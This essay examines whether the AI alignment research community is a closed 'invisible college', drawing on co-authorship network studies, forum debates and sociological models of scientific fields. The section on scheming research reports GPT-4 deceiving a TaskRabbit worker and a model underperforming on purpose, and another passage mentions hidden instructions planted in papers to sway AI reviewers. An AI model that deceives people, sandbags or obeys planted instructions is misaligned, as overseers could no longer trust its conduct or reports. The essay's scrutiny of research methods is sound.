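Critics see this happening in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts inside a model produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Two academic researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave a different explanation in 2024, saying that students need advisers and funders need someone to fund.

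But the enthusiasm had limits. The week Transformer's article appeared, Google DeepMind announced it was pulling back from some of this work. And Hendrycks runs one of the field's better-known nonprofits, so at least one prominent insider felt free to attack a popular topic.

Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, makes the broader complaint that studies of AI safety assume without argument that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. Animals struggle to survive because evolution selected those that did, but AI systems have no such history. Drexler thinks researchers have therefore mistaken one possibility for an inevitability. A shared assumption is a sign of a closed community only if people keep it after hearing good objections, and finding out whether they did would require a history of the whole argument.

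### A community that recruits its own researchers

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues study how the community keeps itself going. They look at web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, and argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. They give the example of an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and decides on a career in reducing risks from AI. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

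Someone on that path gets arguments, friends and career advice from the same community, and so has a lot to lose by deciding that the arguments are wrong. Ahmed and her colleagues say that this culture blends moral convictions with claims to knowledge, so outsiders need to understand the culture before they can judge the claims.

Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, however, and a physics department also trains its own recruits, who make most of their friends there. The alignment community also doesn't seem to depend on any single donor. The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, gave it large sums in 2022 and dissolved the same year when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed's team found that the community was still thriving afterwards.

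The community is good at spreading its ideas. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake their views for a consensus. But influencing newspapers and governments is different from being open to outside ideas. The leaders Crane described used their outside ties to bring ideas in.

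### Who checks the work

Researchers usually get strangers to check their work by publishing it. In *Publish or perish*, a post that condenses several conversations, David Krueger (2023) describes people who gave him three excuses for not publishing. They said they didn't need to, didn't know how or didn't have time. He was describing only people outside both universities and the companies that build large models. He told them that strangers might have useful expertise and that machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in alignment. When they still said they were too busy, he concluded that funders should pay only for work that other people can read and use.

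Krueger added, more cynically, that not publishing builds a "moat" around a research topic, because anyone who wants to work on it has to talk to insiders, and that it also protects those insiders from more skilled competitors.

Several commenters objected. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. Another thought boredom was a more likely motive, since formatting a paper and dealing with reviewers is tedious. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of people's behaviour, not necessarily their intentions.

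Free access doesn't help much if outsiders can't follow the text. One commenter who works in mainstream machine learning often found research on LessWrong harder to understand than academic papers. Another commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, and some of them didn't understand an article well enough to say it was wrong.

Outsiders who want to answer on the Alignment Forum itself must also become members, which requires earning "significant trust" from existing members. The site suggests doing this by posting a lot of good alignment writing on LessWrong, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A professor with twenty years of relevant papers might therefore still have to build a record of forum posts. The rule keeps out low-quality posts, but it also lets existing members decide who is qualified to check their work.

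Critics also often accuse the community of reinventing existing work. Researchers in language processing told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. An outsider replying to Krueger cited "semiotic physics", an attempt on LessWrong to understand language models through the mathematics of complex systems, and complained that people there discussed it as though nobody had thought of it before. These are anecdotes, and another commenter thought that machine learning researchers were also bad at comparing their work with earlier work. To measure how often reinvention happens, specialists would need to go through a sample of forum posts and look for older versions of each method.

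### The lesson from the apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) connect closeness among researchers to bad experiments. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, so they know the field well. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

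A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers had raised her like a child and badly wanted her to succeed. They noted her most impressive moments but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace started out just as hopeful about his own chimpanzee, Nim. He then recorded Nim's sessions and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. After he published this in 1979, funders abandoned the field.

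Summerfield and colleagues see similar conditions in research on AI scheming. They write that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community, and that these authors had already argued that superhuman AI might arrive soon. As far as they could tell in July 2025, none of the main papers they reviewed had yet been peer reviewed.

Some of the evidence was also weaker than it sounded. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tricked a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser. In another study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers and then reported that it underperformed strategically. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may simply have been following instructions.

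These are good objections to particular experiments, but they don't show that the authors' closeness caused the flaws. Summerfield and colleagues never measure how much the authors overlap. They also praise the field for releasing code and data, and they single out one Anthropic experiment for its careful control condition. The ape story is stronger evidence for better methods than for more outsiders, because Terrace was an insider who changed his mind after he started recording everything and counting.

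In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also rather harsh on new papers, since nobody has had time to replicate them. The pilot included no papers from other fields for comparison. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations seriously.

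### Counting links between safety and ethics

Critics can cite Roytburg and Miller's work on co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics as evidence that the community is closed. They measured homophily, the tendency of people to link up with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, this is the share of co-author pairs in which both people are of the same kind.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. Four of these conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three cover ethics, fairness or security. They kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". When they tested the keywords on 225 hand-sorted papers, too many irrelevant papers got through, so they had a language model judge each remaining paper's main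 topic from its title and abstract. This left 6,442 papers.

Each paper then got a score:

score = safety keyword matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches).

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety), which gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

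Homophily was 83.1%, so about five in six links joined people in the same camp. If people in two camps of similar size were paired at random, about half the links would be within the same camp. Removing the 400 authors with the most connections raised the figure to 90.7%.

The method of labelling authors probably exaggerates the separation. A joint paper counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it, which pushes co-authors towards the same label. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot, by definition, have shared a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. The links between camps must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom the calculation presumably assigned to one side. Such people are common, as 51% of authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists. Some of that mixing is superficial, though, because the safety list includes ordinary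 words such as "testing" and "validation".

Roytburg and Miller also studied brokers, researchers who link groups that would otherwise have little contact. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their results give this figure for authors. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most routes between any two groups in this network pass through a few well-connected people, so this dependence on a few people has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

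They also calculated how many pairs of authors can reach each other through a chain of joint papers.

| Longest chain allowed | Safety to safety | Ethics to ethics | Safety to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The safety and ethics camps are somewhat separate but still connected. Within five links, a safety author is more likely to reach an ethics author than two ethics authors are to reach each other, though fewer safety–ethics pairs are connected than the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. By seven links, the difference between pairs across camps and the average for pairs within a camp is no longer statistically significant.

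The data also miss the people critics most often have in mind. The data exclude preprints and forum posts, so researchers who never publish at conferences, like those in Krueger's conversations, don't appear. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, has the same gap.

Distance from AI ethics is also different from distance from machine learning as a whole. A roboticist who co-writes two safety papers is counted as a safety author in the data, so the study can't detect that kind of openness.

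AI safety and AI ethics research seem to be converging in subject, even if researchers in the two fields rarely work together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. They have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may recently have made all papers sound more alike. Two groups can also take up the same problem without reading each other's work.

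### What defenders reply

For much of the field's history, few outsiders wanted to talk to alignment researchers. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. That reaction gave alignment researchers good reason to rely on each other, but it is a weaker justification now that interest has grown. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

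Defenders also say that trust saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, found it much easier to take someone he already knew, because he would have to investigate a stranger first. Saving time matters to people who expect superhuman AI within a few years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says such people may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Summerfield and colleagues agree that releasing rough results early is sometimes right when models change every few months, but they think the field has gone too far towards speed.

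Conference review can also be poor, because reviewing is unpaid and hard, and some overworked academics hand the job to ChatGPT. The organisers of ICML, a major machine learning conference, condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win a favourable AI review. A commenter on Krueger's post who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong much preferred the forum, where experts discuss a piece in public instead of in private. Another commenter thought that preparing work for a machine learning conference could cut some people's research output by half or more.

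*Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for peer review on the grounds that many communities have tried to design the best institution they could for finding the truth together, and nearly every discipline has adopted peer review. It describes the people who chose peer review to forum readers as "about as good as you are" and as having worked on the problem for longer.

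Bad reviews are a good reason to avoid conferences but not outside readers, since a researcher can post a clearly written preprint without waiting for a reviewer, as several people suggested to Krueger. One of his critics had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, but said he kept in close touch with neuroscientists. Another commenter replied that he was unusually proactive and that most people in the community would do well to copy him. If so, the community's openness depends on the few people who make that effort.

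### Measuring openness over time

Both sides are arguing about a trend that nobody seems to have measured. A fair count would include forum authors as well as conference authors and would track three figures each year: the share of co-authors who had not worked on alignment before, the share of citations that go to work from outside the community, and the share of recruits who arrive without going through the community's own training programmes. It would have to classify people by what they had done before each joint paper, so that an outsider was not counted as an insider for having co-written it.

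The figures would be hard to interpret without comparing them to another field's, because growth alone changes them. As a field grows, its members have more colleagues to work with and more of each other's papers to cite, so the share of collaborators and citations from outside may fall even if nobody is excluding outsiders. Research on algorithmic fairness would be a reasonable comparison because it is also young, with two main conferences that began in 2018. Roytburg and Miller have released data that cover it, as have Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh.

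The critics are right that the community excludes outsiders if alignment's outside shares have stayed flat or fallen since ChatGPT greatly increased interest in the field, while those in fairness research rose. If the two fields have moved together, alignment researchers probably kept to themselves mainly because, for years, hardly anyone else wanted to join them.

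## The case for a sharper definition or a different model

Counting outsiders requires a rule for deciding who the insiders are, and Price and Crane left none. Sociologists who took up their work in the 1970s soon complained about this. Some wanted a tighter definition of the invisible college. Others thought a different kind of group explained changes in science better, and their models suit some parts of the alignment community that Price and Crane's model fits badly.

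### What a growth curve can show

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom, reviewing Crane's book, called her theory of growth "too simple". He and other critics thought that straight lines or exponentials fitted most of her graphs as well as the S-shaped curve did. Chubin (1985), in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, quotes the review at length and uses its complaints to organise the research of the following decade.

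The logistic equation shows why the fit is such a poor guide. Write x for N/K, the share of its ceiling that an area has reached. The number of newcomers per year is then

dN/dt = rK · x(1 − x).

When x is 0.1, the area is still growing at 90% of the exponential rate, and with untidy data the two curves would be indistinguishable. Between x = 0.3 and x = 0.7, the product x(1 − x) stays between 0.21 and 0.25, so the area gains nearly the same number of people every year and its graph looks like a straight line. An area with a flourishing college could therefore produce the line that Crane took as a sign that no college existed. Only data from after growth has clearly slowed can distinguish the S-curve from the other curves.

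Alignment research has no such data yet. In Kirchner and colleagues' collection, yearly output doubled about every 14 months between 2017 and 2022. Growth at this speed is not evidence of an invisible college, because the NIH's mailing lists grew about as fast and were far too large to be invisible colleges.

Hagstrom also doubted the direction of causation. Crane suggested that an area needs a connected network to grow, but Hagstrom pointed out that her weakly organised areas might have been very young or very old. He also complained that she wrote almost nothing about the ideas that the mathematicians and sociologists she studied worked on. Crane largely conceded this in 1989, when she recalled that the early studies dealt much more with how scientists communicate than with what they communicate. Harvey makes a related criticism, that the approach treats work as accepted knowledge once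 it has circulated inside a college. Members can circulate a draft without accepting its claims.

### Where the group ends

In 1975, the sociologists Michael Mulkay, Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar described research networks as shifting groupings without clear boundaries. In their account, a network starts with people who pursue vague problems and barely communicate. It grows as they talk more and negotiate a consensus, which the scientific elite influences most. Consensus then leaves less to discover, careers become scarcer, and people move to other areas. The membership of such a network changes every few years.

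Gilbert and Woolgar turned this into an objection to Crane's graphs. If a specialty has no natural boundary, the analyst has to choose which publications to count, and that choice affects the curve. It also affects who appears to be in the core. Chubin notes that such counts make a few persistent authors look central and a larger, transient set look peripheral. He warns against concluding that the peripheral authors contributed nothing to later ideas.

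Studies of alignment research have this problem. Kirchner and colleagues counted mostly informal writing, while Roytburg and Miller counted no forum posts. A theorist who writes only on the Alignment Forum could belong to the core in the first count and be missing from the second. Roytburg and Miller also left out authors with a single paper because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. This is reasonable, but it removes many of the people Crane would have called transients.

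Chubin collected more than 300 studies of research communities from the decade after Crane's book. He lists fifteen names for such groups from these studies, including "social circle", "problem area", "theory group" and "cognitive region". Few of the names kept a fixed meaning. The studies fell into three kinds. Some researchers inferred a community from publication counts, some insisted on finding actual ties between people, and others reconstructed single cases in detail from participants' accounts.

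Chubin preferred the term "research circles" for groups with no clear boundary, formal leader or membership list. A researcher may belong to two or three at once and leave them during a career. This probably describes how researchers work more accurately than a college with a fixed membership does, but it is hard to imagine a group of researchers that would not count as a circle.

He quotes another sociologist, David Edge, who suspected that a specialty may already have done its best work by the time anyone studies it. Something like this may have happened in alignment. The forum theorists looked most like an invisible college in 2022, but their kind of work has since shrunk to a small part of the field.

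### Contact and the traces it leaves

The communication researcher Leah Lievrouw made a different complaint in *The Invisible College Reconsidered* (1989). An invisible college is supposed to consist of informal contact, but researchers usually look for it in the products of that contact, such as co-authored papers, citations and lists of who received whose drafts. These show that something passed between two people, but not how often they talked or what they talked about. The sociologist Harry Collins raised a related objection that such studies miss know-how people can't put into words.

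Author lists can overstate or understate how much researchers interact. A company paper with 30 authors adds 435 links to a co-authorship network, though some of the 30 may never have spoken. The network also has no link between two researchers who argue every week in comments on each other's Google Docs but never write a paper together.

Roytburg and Miller defend co-authorship as the most direct sign of collaboration and of engagement with a colleague's research agenda. They consider citations noisier because people cite for many reasons. Their case against citations is good, but the twentieth author on a long paper may have engaged very little with a colleague's agenda. Lievrouw's complaint applies to both measures, because neither records conversations.

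Alesia Zuccala, an information scientist, tried to settle the definition in *Modeling the Invisible College* (2006). She defined an invisible college as a set of interacting researchers who share interests within a specialty and often publish on it. In her account, they communicate formally and informally to work towards important goals in the subject, even though they may belong to distant institutions. Her definition combines the structure that Price and Crane measured with the contact that Lievrouw found missing from their measurements. It also distinguishes the college from the specialty, since publishing on a subject isn't enough for membership.

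The definition still sets no minimum amount of contact, so it might include two people who met at one retreat and exclude someone who reads everyone's drafts and organises the workshops but rarely publishes. Anyone who applies it to alignment has to add a threshold, such as one exchange about unfinished work every three months, and then check how membership changes under a different one. If the same few dozen names come up under any sensible threshold, there is a group to study. If membership jumps from 15 to 150 when the threshold moves from three months to six, then Mulkay, Gilbert and Woolgar were right that such groups have no clear boundary.

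### Trading zones

Zuccala's definition requires members to work towards common goals. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, was interested in people who cooperate without common goals. In *Trading Zone*, he divides twentieth-century physics into theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. Each group has its own journals and meetings, and the theorists and experimenters often disagree about what exists and how to demonstrate it. He argues that the groups still work together, as traders from different cultures do. The traders agree on the terms of exchange without having to agree on what the goods mean. If they keep trading, they build up a shared language, which may start as a few technical words, grow into a pidgin and occasionally become a full language.

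In a later essay, *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison imagines swapping a salt shaker for a statuette. The statuette may be a religious object to one person and a decoration to the other, but they only have to agree that the swap is acceptable. He calls this "incomplete coordination".

Reward modelling, the method behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a fairly good example of a trading zone in alignment. Safety researchers wanted a way to teach AI systems preferences that nobody could write down as rules. Companies used the same method to make chatbots that customers would like. Neither side had to adopt the other's view of what the method was for. The social scientists who mapped co-authorship across 200 well-known safety papers also lean towards the trading-zone model.

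Galison observes that invisible colleges, when defined by preprint exchange, often fall within his groups rather than between them. If alignment is a trading zone, half-finished arguments should therefore mostly stay within each group, while methods, test results and computing time pass between groups. Price and Crane would expect the leading researchers in universities, companies and nonprofits to send each other half-finished arguments too.

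Galison's model depends on the sides being different cultures. He accepts that no culture is pure or fixed, and asks only that it change slowly compared with what stays the same. But some alignment researchers, such as Paul Christiano, have worked on several sides. People who carry the same ideas from a company to a nonprofit to a government look more like members of one culture spread across several employers. The model seems more plausible for the boundary between a company's safety researchers and the colleagues who build its products.

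The community's vocabulary also doesn't suit a trade language, which has to be simple enough for both sides to use. Navaie, summarising Ahmed's research, lists shared jargon and close-knit networks among the sources of the community's influence. Machine learning researchers have complained that they can't follow forum posts.

Galison's swap is between two willing equals, but many exchanges in AI are not. *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* describes how Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman sorted trading zones by power and by how far the participants share a language. In an "enforced" zone, the other participants have no access to an elite's expertise. This is roughly the position of an outside tester who may query a company's model but not see how the company trained it. In a "subversive" zone, one side's language overwhelms the other's.

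Some people fear the second outcome for AI safety and AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study, reports that experts welcomed conferences meant for both fields but felt these still favoured safety, since "the safety groups have money and presence". They thought the two fields shared goals but differed in methods, and they found it hard to reach the right people. This is nearly the opposite of Galison's case, in which people trade happily without sharing goals.

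### Coherent groups

Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins argued in *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972) that contact alone doesn't change a science. The groups that change one have an intellectual leader, an organiser, a place to train people and a programme of work. The leader and the organiser can be different people.

Mullins turned this into a sequence of stages, which he first worked out from the phage group, biologists who studied heredity using viruses that infect bacteria. Harvey (2012) describes the stages in *Social Research Glossary*. At first, a few scientists see a problem in a new way, perhaps without knowing each other. They then begin to communicate regularly in twos and threes, which is roughly an invisible college. If things go well, a cluster forms at one or a few institutions, usually with some students and at least three researchers who hold doctorates.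 Finally, the students succeed, the cluster spreads to other places, and the work becomes a specialty with regular routes for training and hiring. By then most members no longer know each other, and the community spirit has gone. Most groups never get that far, and Mullins thought those groups had no effect on the course of science.

A college is therefore a phase in this model, and many colleges never develop beyond it. Crane thought a college needs many outside ties to stay healthy, but Mullins expected outside contacts to narrow as a cluster forms, especially among the students, and considered this closure a normal part of a successful group's growth. If he is right, a yearly count of alignment's outside ties should fall and then recover as trained people spread out. Critics who counted those ties at their lowest point would then have mistaken a temporary stage for a permanent fault.

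MIRI in its early years came close to being a coherent group, with Yudkowsky's ideas, a theoretical programme and a circle of research associates. But its programme was probably one of the many that did not take hold, and much of the field's growth probably came from people with other programmes. A supporter of the model could say instead that alignment had become a specialty and outgrown its first centre, since many other organisations had appeared by the time MIRI gave up technical research. That seems less likely, because a successful group is supposed to spread its programme, and the share of foundations and strategy work fell steeply as the field grew.

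The field now trains researchers, but not in a single research programme. Transformer describes a "parallel universe" in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the community. MATS is a large part of it, but its mentors pursue several lines of research, some of which compete. MATS may contain a few coherent groups, each around one mentor.

Unclear names are another sign that the field has not consolidated. Mullins expected members and outsiders to give a cluster a recognised name. *Building and Governing AI Systems*, a 2026 paper on social workers' role in the technology industry, notes that the names for concern about AI have changed from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety.

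The model's stages are hard to test, because any loose group can be described as being at an early stage and any group that breaks up can be described as having succeeded. Harvey adds that Mullins treated money and posts as outside conditions and never explained how groups get them.

### Scientific and intellectual movements

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, by the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), gives money and academic jobs a much more central role. It describes organised efforts to advance a research programme that other scholars resist. This resistance is essential, because without it the participants would simply be doing research.

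Their theory has four propositions. A movement is more likely to start when high-status thinkers are unhappy with the main ideas of the day. It is more likely to succeed if it has funding, jobs and prestige, and if its members have places where they can repeatedly meet possible recruits. It also has to present its ideas in terms that fit the concerns of people already in the field.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, knew this theory well enough to interview its co-author Scott Frickel about it. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked who might use such research. Frickel thought the obvious users were academics who wanted to change the direction of their field. In his view, good ideas are necessary but not enough, and their champions also have to build alliances. Muehlhauser was evidently thinking about how intellectual movements succeed, though the interview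 doesn't show that MIRI followed the theory as a plan.

Student clubs are the clearest sign of a movement in alignment. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to launch a Stanford initiative that supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group. The group was one of dozens of university AI safety clubs the foundation had helped support within a year. Effective altruism's local chapters had already brought in many members, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety community exists but its impact is uncertain*. A movement can keep meeting its recruits through such clubs and chapters.

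If the movement model is right, new researchers should come from campuses with funded clubs, even when no well-known alignment researcher works there. Price and Crane would expect them to come from wherever members of the core teach. Someone could compare universities that have a funded club but no such researcher with universities that have such a researcher but no funded club, and count how many students from each group are working on alignment five years later. Donors probably choose campuses where students are already keen, so a fairer comparison would be between clubs that received a grant and clubs that applied in the same year but were turned down.

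The community's survival after the FTX Future Fund collapsed is at most weak evidence against the movement model, because other donors stayed. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety research at $336 million. ChatGPT also came out within weeks of the collapse and drew in people who might never have joined otherwise.

Movements also differ from invisible colleges in the feedback they get. In Crane's account, newcomers join a research area because it keeps producing interesting results. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter that treats this work as a philanthropic movement, observes that some of the harms the movement aims to prevent may lie in the future, so nobody can yet learn much about which strategies work. Such a movement could keep recruiting for years through its arguments and funding,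 whether or not its research was good.

Frickel and Gross didn't derive their four propositions from a systematic comparison of movements. Frickel said in the interview that single case studies reveal little about the wider conditions that produce movements, and that he wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries. Their theory also overlaps with the invisible-college model it might replace. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, lists personal networks, including "invisible colleges", as one of the resources a movement can draw on, so alignment could easily be a movement that contains an invisible college.

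### Facts that fit all four models

Several of the facts people cite most often about alignment don't help to choose between the models. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) describes AI safety as a field whose research circulates largely as preprints from company laboratories, but this would be expected under any of the models. Members of a college would post preprints to exchange results quickly, traders to show what they have to offer, a coherent group to spread its programme, and a movement to reach recruits and donors.

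The pattern of a few prolific authors and many occasional ones fits several models equally well. The prolific authors could be the core of a college, the people who handle trade between groups, the heads of training centres, or a movement's best-known champions. Rapid growth and the concentration of researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area don't help to choose between the models either, since each model gives a reason to expect both.

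The models may also describe different periods in one person's career. A student might hear about alignment at a funded club, train with a MATS mentor, join a few colleagues who read each other's drafts, and later build a method that a company adopts for its own reasons. Each model fits part of this career, but they differ on which part the student could not have done without. Researchers could ask recent recruits who first interested them in the subject, who paid for their first six months, and whose unpublished work they had read before they chose a problem.

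## Is there one connected field with a small core?

All four models assume that alignment researchers have ties to each other, and joint papers are the easiest ties to count. Price and Crane's model also assumes that those ties run through a small core. If alignment researchers formed several groups that never wrote papers together, there might be no single field for an invisible college to lead.

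### Two hundred well-known papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by social science doctoral students, comes closest to mapping the whole field. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, written by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. It links each pair of coauthors and gives each link from a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n − 1). A link from a two-author paper counts as 1, and a link from a 30-author paper counts as about 0.19.

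More than 95% of the authors belong to the giant component, the largest set of people who can all reach one another through chains of joint papers. The figure is almost the same in a second map, which links institutions. There, a paper with *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another adds ln(1 + *ab*) to the strength of the link between them. A paper with ten authors split evenly between two universities adds 3.3, while one with a nine-to-one split adds 2.3.

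Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more of the papers than any university, but elite universities were the most central institutions and the companies ranked much lower. Eigenvector centrality, the measure used, ranks an institution highly if it works with other high-ranking institutions, so papers written only by a company's own staff don't raise its rank.

The students also looked for brokers by measuring betweenness, the number of shortest routes between other people that pass through a given author. People with several affiliations were under 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most of them had changed sectors mid-career, and the students concluded that such people hold the network together.

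These two percentages seem to conflict, probably because far fewer than a quarter of the authors scored above the cut-off. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454 people, and 60% of those would be 272, but 10% of all the authors is 181. Fewer people would score above the cut-off if most authors tied at zero, as seems likely. Anyone with a single paper scores zero, since that person's co-authors are already linked to each other and don't need a go-between.

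If that is the explanation, the method produces part of the result. An author needs at least two papers to score above zero, and usually needs two to show a change of employer. It would be fairer to compare people who moved with people who wrote at least two papers and didn't move. The students say the pattern holds at every threshold they tried, but changing the threshold doesn't remove this problem.

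### Who chose the papers

The students picked the papers by hand to collect what people in the field regard as its canon. They started from landmark papers, followed discussions on X and the forums, searched Google Scholar for prominent researchers, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists.

One commenter thought 200 papers was far too few. MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and the commenter guessed that the published lists of MATS and similar training programmes would add up to 400 or 500, many of them missing from the collection. These programmes also borrow mentors from other institutions, and their fellows may list a university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. Another commenter noted that about 5,000 papers cite just one of the 200, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

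The students agreed to check both points. One of them, Anna Thieser, replied that every purposive sample is opinionated and asked which people or institutions would balance theirs. The students had considered a rule for choosing papers but feared that keywords would distort such a fragmented field. The fear was reasonable, since many irrelevant papers got through the keywords that Roytburg and Miller tried. The students still plan to compare their results with a larger collection.

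They also promised a follow-up post on what they had changed. The closest thing to that post is *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for a sociology conference in August 2026. Thieser and the sociologist Gil Eyal had given a talk with almost the same title in March 2025, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). The abstract keeps the trading-zone interpretation and says that individuals with "hybrid credentials" connect universities and companies. It still describes the collection as purposive and gives no results from a larger one.

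### What 95% can show

The 95% could be read as a sign of an invisible college. For science in general, *A distributed hypergraph model for the full-scale simulation of the collaborations* (2020) treats a giant component as supporting evidence for an invisible college and small separate components as evidence for isolated schools.

But most established fields have a giant component. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* built co-authorship networks from papers published in several sciences from 1995 to 1999.

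| Field | Authors | Authors per paper | Collaborators per author | Share in giant component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 1,520,251 | 3.8 | 18.1 | 92.6% |
| Astrophysics | 16,706 | 3.4 | 15.1 | 89.4% |
| High-energy physics | 56,627 | 9.0 | 173 | 88.7% |
| Condensed matter physics | 16,726 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 84.6% |
| High-energy theory | 8,361 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 71.4% |
| Computer science | 11,994 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 57.2% |

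Newman suspected that the last two figures fell below the usual range of 80 to 90% because the databases missed many papers. In biomedicine the giant component had about 1.4 million members, far too many to read each other's drafts. A field can therefore be almost completely connected whether or not it contains an invisible college.

The 95% figure is on the high side, even for a connected field. *The Complex Network of Evolutionary Computation Authors*, which covers a specialty within computer science, finds just over two-thirds of authors in the largest component. In *Studying the Emerging Global Brain*, which uses papers from 1974 to 2004, the largest component holds only 20% of the authors, although it accounts for more than 40% of the citation impact.

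Long author lists probably explain some of this. With 1,815 different people on 200 papers, the alignment papers in the collection must average at least nine authors each. Someone who writes two nine-author papers with different colleagues connects 17 people, while two two-author papers would connect only three. Weighting the links doesn't correct for this, because even a weak link puts two people in the same component.

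Newman had similar doubts about high-energy physics, where papers also averaged about nine authors. He thought it unlikely that anyone could know 173 collaborators well, and noted that some co-authors on very large projects have never met. He took a large giant component as a healthy sign in the other fields, since most pairs of co-authors know each other.

The size of the component also doesn't show whether there is a core. Twenty researchers with eleven papers each could connect 200 papers that otherwise share no authors, but so could 199 researchers with two papers each, arranged in a chain. The giant component would include all 200 papers in both networks, but Price and Beaver would recognise a core only in the first.

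The way the students chose their papers may have raised the figure further. Searching for a prominent researcher's work tends to turn up several papers that are already connected by their shared author. A less selective collection would include more work by people outside the prominent researchers' circle, some of whom may have no links to it.

The 95% figure is still some evidence that the field is connected. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, drew thousands of papers at random from a physics archive and compared them with papers that shared a topic. The random sets lacked the large, dense components that many of the topics produced. So the people who wrote alignment's best-known papers are probably not a set of isolated groups, even if the true figure is somewhat below 95%.

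An invisible college doesn't have to show up as a single component. *Finding Scientific Communities In Citation Graphs* (2020) cites Price and Beaver, who found separate groups of collaborators inside the NIH mailing list they studied.

### Whether a field gets denser as it grows

How a network changes might be a better clue. If newcomers coauthor papers only with the people who brought them in, the field grows without its members becoming more closely connected. The number of links should grow faster than the number of people if newcomers also coauthor with other groups.

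Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, measure this with a simple formula:

E = c·N^α.

Here E is the total number of co-authorship links, N is the number of authors, and c and α are constants for each field. (Their text calls E the number of links per author, but their next equation treats it as the total.) Dividing by N gives the links per author:

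E/N = c·N^(α − 1).

When the number of authors doubles, links per author are multiplied by 2^(α − 1). With α = 1.2, links per author rise by about 15%. With α = 1, they stay the same, so the field grows without getting denser.

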